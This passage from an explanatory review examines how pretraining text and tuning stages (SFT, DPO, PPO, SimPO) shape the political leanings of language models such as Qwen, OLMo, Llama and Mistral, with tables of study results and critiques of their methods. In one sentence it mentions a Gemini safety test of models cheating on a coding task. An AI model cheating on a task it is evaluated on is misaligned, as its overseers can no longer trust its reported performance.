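In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. If the model has a real preference, it should name a different country each time. Bladon and Bent used 28 country pairs, presented each pair in both orders, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers usually did so.

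They measured support for China in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favor. These are the results for the Chinese models, with English prompts:

| Model and developer | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
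| GLM 4, Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2, Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5, 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from nearly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 for China. GLM and Baichuan also moved toward China, while Yi moved slightly away. The three Western models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4, moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction that Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country or region.

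For the Western models, this means only that they moved against China. Tuned Mistral, from a French developer, disfavored France in English prompts (−1.46) and favored it only in French ones (+0.45). Seven models is also a small sample. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that accounts for the sizes of the shifts gives a probability of 3.2%, but Qwen is the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favoring China.

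The result for Qwen is unlikely to be a formatting problem, because its base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two allowed answers. Mistral's base model put less than 0.1% there, so Mistral's shift is unreliable. With invented countries, tuned Qwen favored the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. Telling it to be as neutral as possible cut its support for China by more than half on the question about justified actions but did not remove it. When it explained its reasoning before choosing, the score fell to +0.84.

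A base model that always answers A or B may still be ignoring the scenario, which would also produce a score near zero. Bladon and Bent accept that tuning might have made a hidden preference measurable, but they think the Qwen comparison favors the view that tuning introduced the preference. That comparison is the best evidence here that tuning can create a lean, although not one between left and right. The Western models and most of the Chinese models moved in opposite directions, so tuning does not push every model toward the same position on every subject. Bladon and Bent cannot tell which part of tuning was responsible, or whether any developer intended the shift.

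Ryan and colleagues asked whose opinions tuned models come to resemble. They used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in seven countries had answered, and compared Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with four chat models built on them. For each model, they subtracted its similarity to another country from its similarity to the United States. A positive figure means that the model is closer to Americans:

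| Closer to the US than to | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

All four chat models showed similar trends, and all went from being closer to Nigerians' opinions to being closer to Americans'. The comparison with Germany and Australia hardly changed. Durmus and colleagues had found that RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions a model resembled, but they varied the amount of RLHF in a single model. Ryan and colleagues also included the step from a base model to one that follows instructions.

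These shifts are small and may reflect noise, since the base models' apparent similarity to Nigerian respondents could come from partly random answers. Moving closer to average American opinion is also different from becoming more liberal, since the American averages include Republicans.

Ryan and colleagues also found a limit to tuning's effect. They used the reward model that had helped tune Starling, one of the chat models, to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking of countries was close to Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.926). But Starling's own preferences stayed close to those of its base model, Mistral, perhaps because such questions did not come up in tuning.

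### Which comparisons survive the noise objection

The studies differ most in how well they separate a base model's preferences from its failure to answer:

| Study | Models | Instrument | Base result | Tuned result | Control for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, 11 quizzes | 5 base, 24 chat | Forced-choice tests | Near the center, like random answers | Left on most tests | Random reference; retries of invalid replies |
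| Rozado, Europe | Base and chat groups | Policy texts, tone | Mildly left | Over 80% of policy texts left-leaning | Free text |
| Rozado, United States | 6 base, 20 chat | Wording, policy texts, tone, quizzes | Mildly left, but central on quizzes | Left on all four | Several methods; example answers for quizzes |
| Potter and colleagues | 3 pairs | Votes, tone | Pro-Biden in tone; mixed votes | More strongly pro-Biden | Both candidate orders; free text |
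| Faulborn and colleagues | 4 open pairs, 3 other tuned models | Survey and quiz statements | Around zero, unstable | Left in the open families | 30 prompts per statement, including reversals |
| Ryan and colleagues | 2 base, 4 chat, 3 intermediate | International surveys | Closer to Nigeria than to the US | Closer to the US | None for random answers |
| Bladon and Bent | 7 pairs | Conflicts between countries | Mostly near neutral | Six shift toward the developer's side | Both orders, opposite questions, share of usable answers |

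A base model's quiz results could look the same whether it is centrist or fails to answer, so they don't show that tuning turned neutral models into left-leaning ones. Faulborn and colleagues' prompts make the tuned models' position much more certain, but not the base models'. The shift toward American opinion is similarly uncertain.

The free-text results are more reliable. Base models consistently favored the left in Rozado's European and American comparisons, and they favored Biden in Potter and colleagues' policy questions. Random text should not consistently favor the left. Ceron and colleagues, who followed OLMo 2 through its training, similarly found that base models mostly took the same side as the tuned ones, but more weakly. Tuning therefore probably did not create the whole left lean, though these studies cannot show how much of the increase after tuning is only clearer answering.

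Newer base models may be less noisy. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B to react to politicians' social media posts, using five wordings for each post. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, agreement between the wordings was 63% to 70% for the base models and 68% to 74% for the tuned ones. The small difference suggests that base models need not be much less consistent than tuned ones, although a model can also reach high agreement by supporting every post.

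In that study, the share of neutral answers also rose after tuning, from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from zero to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Osman and colleagues do not report whether the remaining answers moved left or right. Tuning can make a model take sides less often, even if it also makes the sides it takes more predictable.

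## Political content in the training text

Base models leaned slightly left when Rozado had them write freely, and their answers favored Biden when Potter and colleagues asked about policy. If those results are not artifacts of the prompts, the most likely source is the training text. In that case, a model may acquire its political lean while learning to predict words rather than through tuning, which may only make its answers clear enough to measure.

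If a model's liberal lean comes from its training text, that text should contain more left-leaning than right-leaning material, and changing it should change the model's politics. Most companies keep their training text secret, so researchers have tested this mainly on open models such as OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the data for every stage of training.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

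Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of documents from the training text of OLMo, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data do not overlap. The 2026 revision of their study covers both OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Most samples had about 145,000 to 475,000 documents after the researchers excluded code, mathematics and text in other languages.

Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labeled each document left, right or neutral. They were instructed to consider partisan wording (such as "death tax" on the right), the positions taken, and whether the document gave only one side. "Neutral" included both balanced political writing and text with no politics in it. When the models disagreed, a left or right label overrode a neutral one, and Gemma's label was used if one model chose left and the other right.

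| Training data | Used for | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (OLMo 2) | Base model | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (OLMo 2) | Base model, final part | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| OLMo 2 SFT data | Tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| OLMo 2 DPO data | Tuning | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Base model | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Base model, final part | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
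| OLMo 3 SFT data | Tuning | 2.3% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | Tuning | 1.9% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Base model | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Base model | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all ten data sets. The tuning data is the most lopsided, but little of it is political. In OLMo 2's SFT data, only about one document in 60 leans either way. OLMo 3 was trained on about 4 terabytes of text before tuning and 3 gigabytes in SFT, so if political documents are about as long as the rest, the base model's training data contained roughly 3,000 times as much political text as the SFT data. The SFT examples could still have a large effect, because they come later and show the model how to answer questions.

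The share of left-leaning text is harder to interpret for the DPO data, because training on a pair of answers that both lean left may have no effect on the model's political leaning.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared many topics, such as the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights, affordable housing and gender equality, while right-leaning ones more often covered taxes, Christianity and gun laws. In the OLMo 3 SFT data, the documents labeled left or right often dealt with stereotypes, diversity and harmful requests. Some of them may therefore be examples of safe behavior rather than arguments about policy.

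As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and 1.34% of RefinedWeb, while right-leaning outlets supplied 0.20% and 0.22%. They call this check classifier-free, but they counted only articles that the classifier had already labeled left or right. They also classed 74 of the 94 popular US outlets on their list as left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of articles, 79% would have come from left-leaning ones, not far below the 85% in Dolma 3. One reason for the imbalance may therefore be that most of the popular news sites on the list lean left.

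### Errors in the labels

On 2,923 news articles that people had labeled, the classifier correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. It labeled most of the others neutral. Perhaps the models doing the labeling lean left and classify moderately left-wing writing as neutral. Whatever the reason, this error makes the imbalance look smaller than it is.

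The researchers also tested the classifier on 145 political documents from Dolma. The accuracy figures imply that it labeled about 10 of the 81 left-leaning documents as right-leaning and about 2 of the 64 right-leaning documents as left-leaning. These errors also make the classifier understate the leftward lean.

Mislabeled neutral documents are a bigger concern, because neutral documents make up more than 90% of every data set. In the news test, the classifier gave 14% of neutral articles a political label. The rate must be much lower for ordinary web pages, since the classifier labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. But if it mislabeled just 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those documents would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. Removing them would lower the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.8 to about 1.3, so the size of the imbalance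 is less certain than its direction.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a collection of web text used to train Google's T5 and PaLM. It found that the text leaned strongly progressive on topics such as abortion rights and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones. In OLMo 2's Dolma dataset, documents opposing free-market policies outnumbered those supporting them by about three to one. If C4 is more typical than Dolma, web text explains chatbots' liberal answers on social issues better than their left-wing answers on economics.

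### Matching documents to models

Ceron and colleagues next compared the positions in the text with the positions of the models. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies. The researchers then gave each data set the same kind of stance score as a model, but counted documents in place of answers. Their counts for OLMo 2's data give these stances, where 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy:

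| Policy | Dolma | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded social welfare | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Restrained public spending | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
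| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |

Dolma leans left on all eight policies, and the tuning data usually leans further left. Some of the SFT figures are based on few documents, such as 73 on public spending. The labels are also less certain for some policies. Two people who labeled the same 200 documents agreed closely on environmental protection but much less on public spending.

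For the models' stances, the researchers used the European quiz statements and repeated prompts of their earlier work. They then calculated the correlation between the eight stances of each model and the eight stances of its training data:

| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 |
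| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia base | The Pile | 0.66 |

The result for Pythia is not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid. The base models' stances were often weak. OLMo 3's base model and Falcon 2 each had no significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four. Pythia also slightly favored restricting migration. But OLMo 3 stayed on the same side of every policy from the base model through SFT and DPO. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between text and model exists before tuning.

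These correlations add little to the finding that both the text and the models lean left. The left-wing position is to support the first four policies in the stance table and oppose the other four. A hypothetical model that took the left-wing position on all eight with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.93 with Dolma, even if it had never been trained on any of it.

It also cannot link a model specifically to its own training text, because the four collections of pretraining text for OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model that matches one will probably match the others.

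A steady correlation also cannot show that tuning changed little, because the correlation would stay the same even if tuning made every stance four times as strong. The results for OLMo suggest that tuning did not reverse the model's positions, but they do not show how much it strengthened them. Ceron and colleagues accept that the correlations do not establish a cause and that the base models' inconsistent answers complicate the comparison.

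Another difficulty is that the text and the models addressed different questions. The models responded to statements from European voting quizzes, such as one saying that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. Most of the training text is English, and the instructions for labeling it left or right referred to Democrats and Republicans. An American article defending Medicare and a model's support for free childcare both count as support for social welfare, though supporting free childcare may be unremarkable in parts of Europe. The study can compare the text and the models on broad policies, but not on specific proposals.

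### Supreme Court cases

A comparison on narrower questions avoids some of these problems. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) uses a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. At least 1,500 Americans answered each question. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled against such a ban, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the ruling.

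The researchers asked eight tuned models each question 30 times, varying the wording and answer order. They then searched five large text collections for documents containing the names of the parties to each case or keywords such as "lethal injection". They used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. In Dolma, they found between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case.

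Two tuned versions of an early OLMo model, which was trained on Dolma, gave answers that correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63 across the 32 cases. Most models' answers had no significant correlation with those of the public, Democrats or Republicans. These results are better evidence than a match on eight policies, because the survey included both liberal and conservative rulings. A model that always took the Democratic side should have matched Democrats better than it matched Dolma.

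But the match was not specific to the text a model had learned from. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, correlated significantly with Dolma and two other collections. The collections may be so similar that a model that correlates with one will correlate with the others. Or the models may lean the same way on the cases as Llama 3 70B, which rated the documents. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with those of a human reader on 60 documents, so its own leanings may have affected some of them. Llama 3 70B's correlation with its approximate training text (0.53) was not significantly higher than its correlation with Democrats (0.48).

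Xu and colleagues also looked for a match with OLMo's tuning data and found none. However, the SFT data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and the preference data for only 10. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a real relationship. They also did not test any base models, so their results cannot show that the models' positions were in place before tuning.

### Training on partisan text

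In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing the training text can cause a political lean. They gave two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, more of their original kind of training on six collections of text of about the same size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and Reddit posts from left-wing, right-wing and nonpolitical forums. They filtered out text that might be hateful.

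The researchers measured the results with the Political Compass. Neither model could reliably fill out a quiz, so they had RoBERTa fill in the missing word in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model classified the reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text, whether left or right. In the largest reported shift, training on left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.61.

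The experiment is good evidence that text can move a model's politics without human ratings or safety training. The shifts usually followed the politics of the text, which noise would not explain, and a 6-point change on the social axis is too large to dismiss easily. Small shifts on this quiz can still be noise, and Kamal and colleagues later found that even nonpolitical text often changes a model's score.

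The experiment gave RoBERTa and GPT-2 concentrated partisan text at the end of their training, whereas a base model today trains on a few left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, scattered among far more nonpolitical text. The experiment therefore does not show that ordinary web text creates the lean of modern chatbots. More partisan text and more passes through it also did not push RoBERTa to the extremes, and its economic score stayed near the center.

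Feng and colleagues also gave the quiz to 14 existing models and found them in all four quadrants. Models related to BERT, an early Google model, were more socially conservative than OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers suggest this is because BERT learned more from books, which tend to be less liberal than modern web pages. They did not test this explanation, and some of the GPT models had also been through RLHF.

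### Evidence from other languages

Waight, Yang and colleagues report in *State media control influences large language models* that models answer questions about governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They attribute this to training data, since state-controlled media shape much of the text available in those languages. The comparison between countries is correlational, and it measures attitudes toward governments, not a left-right lean.

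Bladon and Bent's tests of base and tuned models, however, seem to be evidence against the simple idea that a model adopts the views most common in its training text. They describe Qwen's base model as trained mainly on Chinese-language text, yet Qwen showed a strong preference for China in English only after tuning.

Their other results suggest that the training text still had some effect. When they asked in Chinese, all seven base models moved toward China, by 0.06 to 0.81 in log-odds. Most of the shifts were small, and some may have come from the translations, which imitated the style of China's state news agency. But the base models had no tuning that could explain the shifts, except perhaps GLM, whose released "base" version may already have learned from instruction data. A base model that scores neutral in English may therefore still contain political associations that appear only with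 certain prompts.

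## Which stage of tuning moves a model's positions

Several stages of training separate a base model from the finished chatbot, so comparing the two cannot show which stage changed the answers. People who say RLHF made chatbots liberal are attributing the change to the later part of tuning. *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, tests this by tuning open models and questioning copies saved along the way.

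### Measuring drift

The researchers started with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion, climate action and the death penalty. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries.

Each saved copy wrote five free-form answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or be neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

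*Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these averages over a stage of training:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance after the stage − probability before it

If a model's probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during SFT, its drift in support is +0.15. The drifts for support, neutral and oppose add up to zero, apart from rounding. *Drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability of a stance gets close to its highest or lowest level.

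"Support" here means support for the topic, which is not always the liberal position. In American politics, supporting immigration is liberal, but supporting the death penalty is conservative.

### What the sample answers teach

Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on each base model twice, with different data. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and the researchers used about 256,000 English examples. For Alpaca, text-davinci-003 wrote tasks and answers based on 175 human-written examples, and the researchers trained on about 47,000 of them. These are the drifts on immigration:

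| Model | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.12 | +0.36 | −0.24 | +0.13 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.22 | +0.36 | −0.14 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −0.20 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

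Training on WildChat made all four models much more neutral. In the smaller Llama model, this took less than a tenth of the training. It may have happened even sooner, because each run has only about 11 saved copies of the model and the first already showed the change. Training on Alpaca had a less consistent effect. Support for immigration rose clearly in the Llama models but rose less, or almost not at all, in the Qwen models.

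The drifts roughly match the positions in the tuning data. Among examples similar to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

After the four models were trained on Alpaca, their support for abortion rose by 0.14 to 0.16, while their support for the death penalty fell by 0.03 to 0.08. Bhatia and colleagues note that machine-written training data is often overly agreeable, so Alpaca might simply teach models to agree, but that should have raised support for both. GPT-4o's labels can also be misleading. Support for "racism" rose by 0.06 to 0.13, probably because GPT-4o counted some answers that opposed racism as supporting the topic.

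Two models that OpenAI had already tuned wrote these sample answers. One, text-davinci-003, had been through RLHF and leaned liberal on Pew's questions. The other, GPT-3.5, often declined to give opinions. A new model that imitates such answers during SFT can pick up the effects of OpenAI's preference ratings before its own developer has used any ratings.

The two data sets also differ in size and kinds of tasks, so this comparison does not prove that the stances in the sample answers caused the drift. If they did, removing the liberal answers should reduce a model's lean. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this kind of filtering on OLMo's SFT data for several traits, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. They used several methods to look for the examples responsible for each trait, removed the examples they found and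 retrained the model. Most of the traits, including the liberal lean, hardly changed.

The lean may come from small cues spread over many examples, most of which do not look political. It could also come from the base model, or the methods may have flagged the wrong examples. In any case, replacing an entire data set can change a model's answers much more than removing the examples that seem most responsible.

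This is a problem for researchers who want a neutral starting point. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) warns that existing SFT data may substantially shift a model's values. To avoid this before testing DPO, the paper filters 50,000 SFT examples, removing every one that a language model judged relevant to any of 66 values, and trains on 19,748 of the rest. Rosser and Lee's result suggests that even this kind of filtering may leave some political lean.

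### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the models that had finished SFT. They used about 61,000 pairs of answers from each of two public data sets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The UltraFeedback ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the HH-RLHF comparisons cover helpfulness and harmlessness.

They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Their charts show fairly stable answers on abortion for the smaller Llama model tuned on WildChat. But they also give figures for UltraFeedback on three topics, apparently for the same model, and some of these are not so small:

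| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: oppose | DPO: support | DPO: oppose | SimPO: support | SimPO: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

These drifts are arguably minimal compared with the effect of SFT. On abortion, SFT on WildChat had raised the share of neutral answers by 0.73, far more than any figure in the table. With the same data, PPO and SimPO increased support for immigration and climate action, while DPO mainly increased opposition. UltraFeedback therefore does not seem to push every model to the left.

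On climate, however, "minimal" is hard to defend. SFT on WildChat lowered support for climate action by only 0.03, while PPO and SimPO raised it by 0.20 and 0.27. If the figures describe the same model, SFT turned many opposing answers into neutral ones, and SimPO then turned about as many neutral answers into supportive ones. Over both stages, support rose by 0.24, opposition fell by 0.24 and neutrality barely changed. A researcher who looked only at SFT would conclude that the model had become more neutral and miss most of its move toward supporting climate action.

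Neutral answers became less common with every method and on all three topics. One possible reason is that raters who value helpfulness dislike refusals, which are common among the neutral answers in WildChat. The preference data could then train a model to take sides more often without favoring either side, and the model would mostly take the side it already leaned toward. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

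### Why most preference pairs say little about politics

Bhatia and colleagues think the drifts are small because the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar positions, so the choice between them rarely favors a side. They measured the distance between the stances of the two answers in each pair and found that it was very small for most pairs in both data sets. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

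This distance does not show whether raters preferred the more liberal answer, though. If only a few pairs had answers on opposite political sides, but raters chose the liberal one nearly every time, most distances would be small and the data would still push the model left.

To see what clear differences would do, the researchers made their own preference data. For 9,453 prompts, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. This table shows how much the favored stance increased in the smaller Llama model tuned on WildChat:

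| Method | Immigration, support favored | Immigration, opposition favored | Abortion, support favored | Abortion, opposition favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO changed the model's positions substantially in both directions. When the data favored opposition to immigration, opposition rose by 0.46, neutral answers fell by 0.40 and support fell by 0.06, according to the full results in the paper's appendix. The main text seems to mislabel the 0.46 as the change in support.

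Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO reinforces positions the model already takes but only partly reverses them. The immigration results fit that conclusion better than the abortion results, where opposition rose by 0.90 and must have become the model's answer almost every time. DPO can override what SFT taught when the two responses in each preference pair clearly disagree.

SimPO's effects were much more one-sided. It raised support for immigration and abortion but hardly raised opposition to either, and the results for climate action and gender equality were similar. The model rarely gave opposing answers after SFT, so a modest push toward them may not have made them common. Equally strong preferences for the left and the right may therefore have unequal effects on a model that already leans one way.

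### Why PPO hardly moved the model

Bhatia and colleagues think PPO had little effect because it penalizes moving away from the SFT model. Even if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that oppose immigration, the model being trained should stop shifting toward them once the penalty outweighs any further gain in score. Their tests support this explanation, since stances changed less when the penalty's weight, β, was larger.

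The penalty is probably only part of the explanation. The main runs used a β of 0.05, which in theory still allows a large shift. If raters prefer one of two answers 60–40, a model that starts out giving both equally often would, at the optimum, favor the preferred answer by about 3,300 to 1 (1.5 raised to the twentieth power). DPO has a similar restraint built in, and its β of 0.1 should have kept the model closer to its starting point, but it moved the model much further.

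DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was also 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. In addition, DPO learns directly from the pairs, whereas PPO can only reinforce answers that the model itself writes. If almost none of those answers oppose immigration, PPO has little opposition to reinforce. This cannot explain why PPO also failed to increase support for immigration, so the low learning rate may have mattered more. The ranking of the three methods might change with other settings.

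PPO had a large effect on models tuned on Alpaca. When the data favored opposition, opposition to immigration rose by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54, more than under DPO. The appendix reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen in this test, on every topic and for every method, so one set was probably copied by mistake. Even so, the conclusion that PPO preserves a model's positions seems to hold only for the models tuned on WildChat.

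### When OLMo 3 acquires its values

The models in *Value Drifts* are small, and their tuning was much simpler than a commercial developer's. OLMo 3 is a fuller test because its developer has released copies from each stage of tuning. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) measured the values that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version expressed at each stage. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

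Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. This resembles the loss of neutral answers in the Llama model, and the two may share a source. WildChat supplied 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million examples in OLMo 3's SFT data, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

Sun and colleagues could partly predict the changes without training the model. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, for the answers in the DPO data. They measured how closely the differences between these activations matched the direction associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. The researchers suspect that their method mainly detected the move away from refusing, which would affect many values at once.

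The drop in refusals alone does not show when OLMo 3 acquired a political lean, because a model can refuse less often without moving left or right. Ceron and colleagues found that the model stayed on the same side of eight broad policies from the base model through SFT and DPO. DPO may have made OLMo 3 answer more often without changing which side it took.

Other traits can still change mainly during preference optimization. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct and found that its bias toward harmless options hardly changed during SFT, then jumped at DPO. The Think version of OLMo 3, which is trained to reason at length, went through the same stages without such a jump.

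The likely reason is the preference data. The pairs for Instruct compare chat replies, so they can reward a way of behaving toward users. For Think, the developers paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a much weaker one, which improved Think's math and coding (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Comparing two solutions to a math problem gives a model little information about harmlessness. DPO's effect depended on how the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones, as in the synthetic test.

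Other biases build up gradually. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a general measure of bias, not a left–right score, for four stages of OLMo 3 7B. The total rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT added the most of any stage, but the two later stages together added almost as much.

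SFT also has an advantage in these comparisons because it comes first. It turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, so if the model answers more clearly as a result, that counts as an effect of SFT. Later stages start from a model that already has settled habits. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or by both in either order. It partly addresses the ordering problem by normally using balanced data in every stage before the last. The model therefore usually enters the final stage with no strong preference for either of the two groups being compared, and a preference that then appears is more likely to come from that stage.

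### Open and closed models

Any liberal lean in open models may come from training on sample answers rather than from RLHF. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 changed their stances quickly when they learned to imitate sample answers, and ordinary preference data usually changed them less. RLHF could still be an indirect cause if the sample answers came from an older chatbot that had been through it. The drift on climate also shows that preference optimization is not always a minor influence.

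Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* provides some evidence that SFT also matters most in a closed model. Researchers applied only SFT to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released versions on tests of refusals, harmful answers, cheating on a coding task and difficult ethical choices. None of these tests measured political positions, and the researchers caution against applying the result to other model families.

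The results for public preference data may not carry over to closed models, because companies can have raters compare answers that differ much more in stance. A company might ask raters to compare a one-sided answer about abortion with a balanced one, or to reject answers that break its rules on political topics. These pairs would resemble the synthetic data, which moved the models strongly under DPO. Companies can also repeat the process several times, use a weaker drift penalty, or have people write the sample answers instead of copying them from an older chatbot.

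OpinionQA's scores for OpenAI's older models weakly suggest the opposite order, with the larger change coming at the RLHF stage, though these models are only loosely comparable. The gap between a model's match with Democrats and its match with Republicans grew by 0.008 from davinci to text-davinci-002, which had SFT, and by another 0.019 from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF.

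## Why raters, reward models and safety goals might push left

Sample answers and preference ratings can both change a model's positions, but they make them more liberal only if something in the data, the people who produce it or the goals of tuning favors that side. Suggested causes include the raters' own politics, the scores that reward models give, and the goals of harmlessness and honesty. Models may also pick up liberal views from educated writers or older chatbots. Experiments have tested parts of the explanations involving raters, honesty and older chatbots, but those involving harmlessness and educated writers are still mostly conjecture.

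### Who rated the answers

If most raters are liberal, they may tend to pick the liberal answer when two answers take opposite sides, and tuning will make such answers more common. The Americans whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the InstructGPT labelers in age and education, but that is weak evidence about the labelers' politics.

Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the labelers, and 19 of about 40 responded. Nearly 90% of the respondents had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents, and Americans made up 17%, or about three people. The survey had no question about politics, and it is hard to guess a young Bangladeshi graduate's views on American political issues such as gun laws.

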